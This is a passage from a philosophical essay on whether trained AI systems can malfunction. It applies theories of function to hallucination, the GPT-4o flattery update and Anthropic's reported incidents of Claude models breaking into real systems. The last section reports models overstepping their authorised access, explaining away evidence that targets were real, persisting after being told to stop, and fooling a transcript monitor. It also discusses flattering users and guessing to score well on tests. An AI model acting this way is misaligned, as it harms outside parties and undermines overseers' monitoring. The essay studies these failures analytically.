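Davies's argument depends on exactly what selection favours. Peppered moths vary in wing colour, and where soot had blackened the trees, dark moths survived better because birds overlooked them. Selection there favoured dark wings over pale ones, not wing colour in general, so only dark wings belong to the type that has the function of hiding the moth. By the same reasoning, selection favoured hearts that could pump over hearts that could not. A heart that can't pump lacks the property that defines the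 successful type, so it has no function that it could fail to perform.

Defenders of the selected-effect account could let the type include every variant, but then pale wings would also have the function of hiding moths on black trees. If they include only the successful variants, nothing of that type can be defective.

One reply is that even if a heart must be able to pump to join the type, it can remain in the type after it stops pumping. Many failing hearts worked well for decades, and the argument about moths doesn't show that they lose their function when they fail. This reply doesn't help with hearts that were defective from birth.

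Defenders of selected-effect functions need a type that includes more than the successful variants but not everything. People with Holt-Oram syndrome have a mutation in a single gene, TBX5, and often a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, and it developed in nearly the same way, so defenders can count it as a defective heart. A shapeless lump of tissue in the same place would have the same ancestry, but its development would have gone too wrong for it to count as a heart. It is unclear how abnormal development must be to rule something out, though theories of function generally have borderline cases.

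The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Neander and Alex Rosenberg. They trace the line of inheritance from ancestors to descendants and divide it wherever selection for an effect starts or stops. A trait has an effect as its function if the trait falls within a stretch where selection favoured that effect. They were answering the charge that the theory is circular, but their proposal also helps against Davies, because a trait can fall within the right stretch without being able to do anything useful. It does seem to imply that a pale moth born into a long line of dark ones has defective wings, which perhaps defenders should accept.

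Davies's objection is weaker against functions that come from retention, which is how ordinary training would have to create them on Garson's theory. Selection favoured earlier hearts, so defenders need a reason to group a new, defective heart with them. In a network, training kept the same connection that a memory fault later damages. That connection once did what it is for, so the reply about hearts that used to work is enough. A copy that was already corrupted when it reached the server is more like a heart with a birth defect. But it comes from working weights and may differ from them in one number out of billions, so it is a much easier case for defenders than Holt-Oram syndrome.

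Training can't have kept a connection for an effect the connection never had, so a history of retention can't make a missing capacity a malfunction. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to count more errors as malfunctions.

### Can software malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues contrast dysfunction with "misfunction", in which a thing can do its job but also has an avoidable bad side effect. One of their examples is a gas range that cooked food properly but scorched the floor because it had no adequate heat shield. Cars that pollute were not misfunctioning as long as no comparable car could avoid polluting, though that may change as cleaner cars become widely available.

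Floridi and colleagues argue that software can't dysfunction. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7, not 12. No copy does worse than the others, and each does what its code specifies, so the mistake is the programmer's. If a program fails because of a scratched disc or a faulty memory chip, they are inclined to blame the hardware, though they admit this is debatable.

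Floridi and colleagues hold that a single copy of a program cannot misfunction either. In 2008 an update to the game *EVE Online* included a file with the same name as one that the operating system needed in order to start, and several thousand computers then failed to start. The fault was in the design, so there were no normal copies of the update for comparison. At most, one type of software misfunctions by comparison with a similar type that lacks the side effect. They doubt that even this is a genuine malfunction, since it is always due to an error of design or specification. Two of them, Fresco and Primiero, had already argued in *Miscomputation* (2013) that malfunction in the usual sense is only one of several ways in which a computation can go wrong.

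If the argument is right, every software failure without a hardware fault is a design error, and software engineers bear more responsibility for failures than the makers of other things. De Haas and Houkes (2025) draw this implication, among others, in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, but they reject the argument. They explain on their website, Understanding Software (2025), that it assumes software is self-contained and fixes how the machine will behave. They think modern software and computers are too complex for either assumption to hold. Often there is no single answer to what failed, why it failed, or who could have anticipated it.

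### Are trained weights software?

Floridi and colleagues define software as an ordered sequence of instructions that a machine can execute. A network's weights don't strictly fit this definition, because they are numbers used by a separate program that contains the instructions. But the weights determine much of what the network does, as instructions do in ordinary software, so the argument might still apply to them.

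It applies fairly well to copies. Copies of a released model are alike unless something goes wrong, and Floridi and colleagues could again blame the hardware. However, an altered weight can outlast the fault that altered it. Suppose the server saves the damaged weights before an engineer replaces the faulty memory chip. The network will still misread digits on the new chip, and on any other machine that loads the file, because the defect is now in the weights. Floridi and colleagues could answer that the file is a perfect copy of a different model rather than a faulty copy of the original. This is very close to Davies's argument, and the reply based on descent works here too.

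The claim that software always satisfies its design is harder to apply to weights, because nobody wrote the weights of the postcode network the way somebody wrote the code that added instead of multiplying. The weights can't fail to compute the mapping they compute, but that mapping is their "function" only in the mathematical sense. They can easily fail to do what the post office wanted. Floridi and colleagues would call that a design error, which seems fair when the engineers chose blurred photographs but less fair when they did everything right.

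Training usually begins from random weights, so the same procedure can produce networks of different quality. Suppose the post office trains 20 networks in the same way, and 19 misread about 2% of digits while one misreads 6%. Floridi and colleagues accept that a thing's type depends on the level at which we describe it. If the type is "networks trained in this way", the network that misreads 6% is less reliable than people can justifiably expect, which is how Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction. So a trained network can dysfunction in a way they think software can't, with no hardware fault and no obvious mistake by its designers.

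Misfunction is easier to find. Some ChatGPT models had a habit of mentioning goblins in answers that were often otherwise fine. The habit gave some users a reason to prefer another model, and it was avoidable, since other models didn't have it. By Floridi and colleagues' definition, the models with the habit arguably misfunctioned as a type. On the selected-effects theory, however, mentioning goblins may have been one of their functions, at least in the "Nerdy" setting, where training had rewarded it.

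The table gives each view's verdict on whether the postcode network is malfunctioning, in the narrow sense that excludes design faults.

| Kind of failure | Selected-effects view | Intention-based view | Causal-role view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome success (it learned the clerks' mistake) | No | No, but a design fault | No, if the capacity to explain is matching the clerks |
| Conditions not Normal (smeared ink) | No | No, but a design fault if the plan covered wet post | Depends which conditions are normal |
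| Damage (a corrupted weight) | Yes, unless Davies is right | Yes | No for Cummins; yes given a standard of normal working |
| Missing capacity (3s and 8s) | No for Garson; perhaps for Millikan | Usually no, but a design fault; yes for one bad network from a good procedure | No |
| New use (marking homework) | No | No | No |

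## Hallucination, flattery and real-world break-ins as test cases

The postcode network is invented, so we can make its training and its owner's wishes as clear as we like, but real cases are less clear. We can test how far the distinctions help on three documented failures of language models: false answers, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and break-ins by models during security tests. For each, we can ask whether the behaviour was a failure by the standard of the training objective, and then by the standard of developer intent.

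### Why true training text still produces false answers

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace errors like this to pre-training, and their argument holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

The argument compares producing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting. We count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but false statements. We then test this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements of the kind found in the training text and half of it false statements chosen at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

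err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_c is the share of the mixture the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the kind of text it is learning from.

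Suppose the training text omits a person's birthday. There are 365 possible statements, and a model with no other information does best to give each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_c is 0.5. Since no statement is above the threshold, δ is 0. The formula then gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, on the share of the model's answers that are false. The model actually picks a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

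A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But if its training text normally states the date, δ would be close to 1, and pre-training works against a large δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss when we scale the model's probabilities for the statements above the threshold up or down, so as long as δ is large, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise admits ignorance would be easy to build, but it would be a terrible model of text.

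The result also predicts which facts a base model will get wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This relies on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of things seen in it only once. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often.

A model that states a false birthday is hardly failing by the standard of pre-training. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities fit the text, and a model that lacks a fact fits the text best by spreading its probability over the possible answers. In Sober's terms, there was selection for fitting the text, and false dates were a by-product.

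We can define hallucination relative to a model's training source or relative to the world. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, uses an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. On this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. It could repeat Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating, and a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues instead define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which makes the world the standard. The two definitions agree in Kalai and colleagues' proof only because it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods.

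### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think that it often fails to because of how developers grade models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, the guess earns

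0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

and the model does better to abstain. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes an answer worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose that the established tests should adopt such penalties and state the threshold in each question. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

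A test used to grade models can shape them only if developers train with a similar right-or-wrong reward or choose between versions by their test scores. Both are plausible and belong to a model's training history, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from either. If they are right about the cause, guessing was selected for, because it raised the scores of the versions that did it. A false birthday is then an unlucky result of a policy that training favoured, much as a vervet's false alarm is an unlucky result of one that natural selection favoured.

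Judged by what developers intend, the answer looks like a plain failure. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, and developers don't want their products to invent birthdays. But they also want high scores on the tests that customers and rivals look at. As long as those tests reward guessing, the two aims conflict, and a developer who trains only for honesty may rank lower.

### The dispute over the word

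Critics of the word "hallucination" often object that it implies something has gone wrong inside the model. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu made this case in Undark in 2023, in *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. In medicine, hallucinations and confabulations (false memories that fill a gap) come from an apparent malfunction. They argue that when ChatGPT states that Mars has 2.5 billion inhabitants, it is doing exactly what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce a plausible reply and guess when its data run out. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Hicks and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), similarly hold that the designers aimed for convincing text rather than accurate text, and that the model produces true sentences only because they are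 often likely ones.

Both arguments move quickly from the training objective to the designers' aims. Pre-training selects for likely text, but ChatGPT has also been post-trained, partly to make its answers more accurate. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) start from that purpose in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. They say a chatbot tuned on human feedback is supposed to give correct answers, so a false one is a mistake.

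They nevertheless reject all three metaphors. Hallucination is a kind of perception, whereas a chatbot produces language. Confabulation involves a person's attempt to make sense of their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Even the mildest form of bullshit requires an agenda, and they deny that ChatGPT has one. They call the mistakes "issues", a loose term for any problem with developing or using software. They avoid "bug" because a bug is software that fails to run as its programmers intended, and these mistakes seldom come from one. A system built to find general patterns will work most of the time and go wrong where the facts don't fit the patterns.

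*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a marginal bug, when the fault is in the design of language models, which have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false. On this view, a model differs from a bullshitter, who understands the standard of truth but ignores it, because the model has no concept of truth. This seems too strong if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that tuning for accuracy can give internal states the function of tracking facts. A state with that function can succeed or fail at tracking facts whether or not the model has a concept of truth.

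Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, offer the makings of a reply to everyone who says that falsehood is simply what these models produce. They argue that the outputs of a merely pre-trained model have no descriptive function, meaning that they aren't for describing how things are. Tuning for correctness, or for "groundedness" in sources, may give them one. A false statement would then fail to do what it is for. (Butlin and Viebahn still deny that the model *asserts* anything, because nobody can hold it to account as they would a speaker.)

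This reply rebuts the claim that nothing has failed, but it doesn't show that the model is malfunctioning in the narrow sense. A model that never saw the birthday lacks a capacity but isn't damaged. The Undark essay is therefore right that false answers aren't malfunctions, but wrong to infer that the model is behaving exactly as designed, unless "designed" covers only the training objective. Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, could count them correctly. Because no fact was missing, Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors to a model poorly suited to the task.

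### The update that flattered its users

Training rewarded a harmless quirk in the goblin case, but it seems to have rewarded worse behaviour in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

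An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the fuller account, OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably increased the flattery further because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

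Some invented numbers show how this can happen without any signal being faulty. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank: 1 − 0.5w

flattering: 0.4 + 0.5w

With w at 0.5, the frank answer scores 0.75 and the flattering answer 0.65. Raising w to 0.7 puts the flattering answer ahead by the same margin. Each signal still measures what it did before, but training now pushes the model toward the flattering answer.

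The update did well on most of OpenAI's tests before release, though none of them specifically measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. So flattery probably helped the update twice, first in training and then when OpenAI chose between versions.

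The flattering answers were successes by the standard of the training objective, and on the selected-effects theory, pleasing users was plausibly one of their functions. The evidence is weaker than in the goblin case, where staff measured how often the reward was higher for answers with creature words. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says several changes may have contributed. If users were actually rating answers highly for something else, such as a warmer tone, and flattery merely came with it, then there was selection of flattery but not selection for it.

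Developer intent was also mixed. OpenAI wanted people to like the model, and released the update partly because they did. But its Model Spec explicitly discourages flattery, and the company's quick withdrawal of the update suggests that it meant this. On the intention-based view, then, the update had a design fault. Willison (2025) calls it "an AI personality bug", which fits the definition of a bug as software that doesn't run as intended, and compares OpenAI's account to the reports engineers write after an outage. But engineers usually end an outage by repairing something, and here there was nothing to repair. OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap and then restored the previous version of the model.

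### Models that broke into real systems

After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve finding information hidden on a fictional target's computers. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company has since found a fourth case, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

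In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. But in September it judged that the models had been misaligned. They had shown "biased reasoning", reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

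There is a good case for blaming the conditions. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar drew the same lessons from Anthropic's case as from an earlier break-in by an OpenAI agent, which McKerchar had called mainly a containment problem. In a sealed exercise, a model can reach only systems that are part of the exercise, so attacking them does no harm. None of the instructions said which systems were off limits. Many of the tasks in Claude's training also took place in simulations, where "this is only a simulation" was true. If the models' past successes depended on those conditions, the open connection is like the rain that smeared the ink on the envelopes, and on the selected-effects view the models were not malfunctioning.

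But the evidence here was legible, unlike a digit hidden by smeared ink. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded this at only about 1% of its steps.

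Anthropic also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, and changed the evidence. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It therefore took stronger evidence to change the model's actions than to change its statements, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about its surroundings.

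Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the reruns. They start partway through, so the model's own earlier steps are already in its context and may make it more likely to continue. A reminder of the task's limits made the model stop 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Some of what Anthropic calls bias may be this tendency to continue what the model has already started.

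The blame is divided differently in the other cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but treated the attack as authorised. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut how often it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a second misconfiguration prevented it, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. The conditions explain much more of that case, and Anthropic is less worried by it.

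A separate incident suggests that the misconfiguration wasn't necessary for this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

It is unclear whether training selected for any of this, and Anthropic found no single cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so reward doesn't seem to have been strengthening it. Persistence is a better candidate for a selected effect, since a model that gives up early finishes fewer tasks.

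Anthropic's choice of which version to release also mattered. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for stopping, and another version without those tasks. Staff found the second much more usable, and the company released it. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

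The verdict is mixed by the standard of the training objective, because reward roughly favours carrying on until the task is done, but nothing shows that training favoured explaining evidence away. The models failed by the standard of developer intent, because Anthropic wants Claude to behave well even when other safeguards break down. "Misaligned" here means failing by that second standard, which a model can do without being broken. Every copy of Mythos 5 presumably shares the tendency. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The tendency is more like what Floridi and colleagues call misfunction, an avoidable bad side effect, than like damage.

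### What the choice of word changes

None of the three failures came from a damaged copy, so an engineer who took "malfunction" literally and compared the stored weights with the originals would have found no difference. The engineer would have learned more by examining the rare facts and the grading for the false birthdays, the balance of rewards and the release decision for the flattery, and both the network and the training for the break-ins.

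Anthropic's change of wording had consequences of this kind. An operational failure calls for better isolation and stricter rules for outside testers, and the company introduced both. Misalignment also calls for changes to training and new tests of the model itself. The diagnosis also affects which safeguards to trust. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic would have had little reason to run that comparison if it had kept calling the problem an operational failure.

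The choice of word can also shift responsibility. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like "hallucination" partly because it disguises a weakness in their product. They use "issue" instead, which extends responsibility to users, who they think should help detect mistakes. Kalai and colleagues extend it to everyone who runs or relies on the tests, because one company alone can't change what the rankings reward. "Misaligned" risks making the model sound like the culprit, although people chose its training tasks and decided which version to release.

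Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* instead holds whoever deploys the system responsible. In the story, the enchanted broom floods the house by carrying water exactly as instructed, so the fault lies with the apprentice who couldn't control it. The article's modern example is Tessa, a chatbot that replaced the human staff of an American eating-disorder helpline in 2023 and was giving out weight-loss tips within days. The comparison suits Tessa better than Mythos 5, which was not instructed to attack outsiders and had plenty of evidence that it was doing so.

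People harmed by a failure may not need to settle these questions. Davis (2025), in *Your chatbot, your responsibility?*, describes a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot's answer contradicted the policy it linked to, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The airline was responsible for the information on its website, whether the chatbot was broken, badly designed or working as its training had shaped it.
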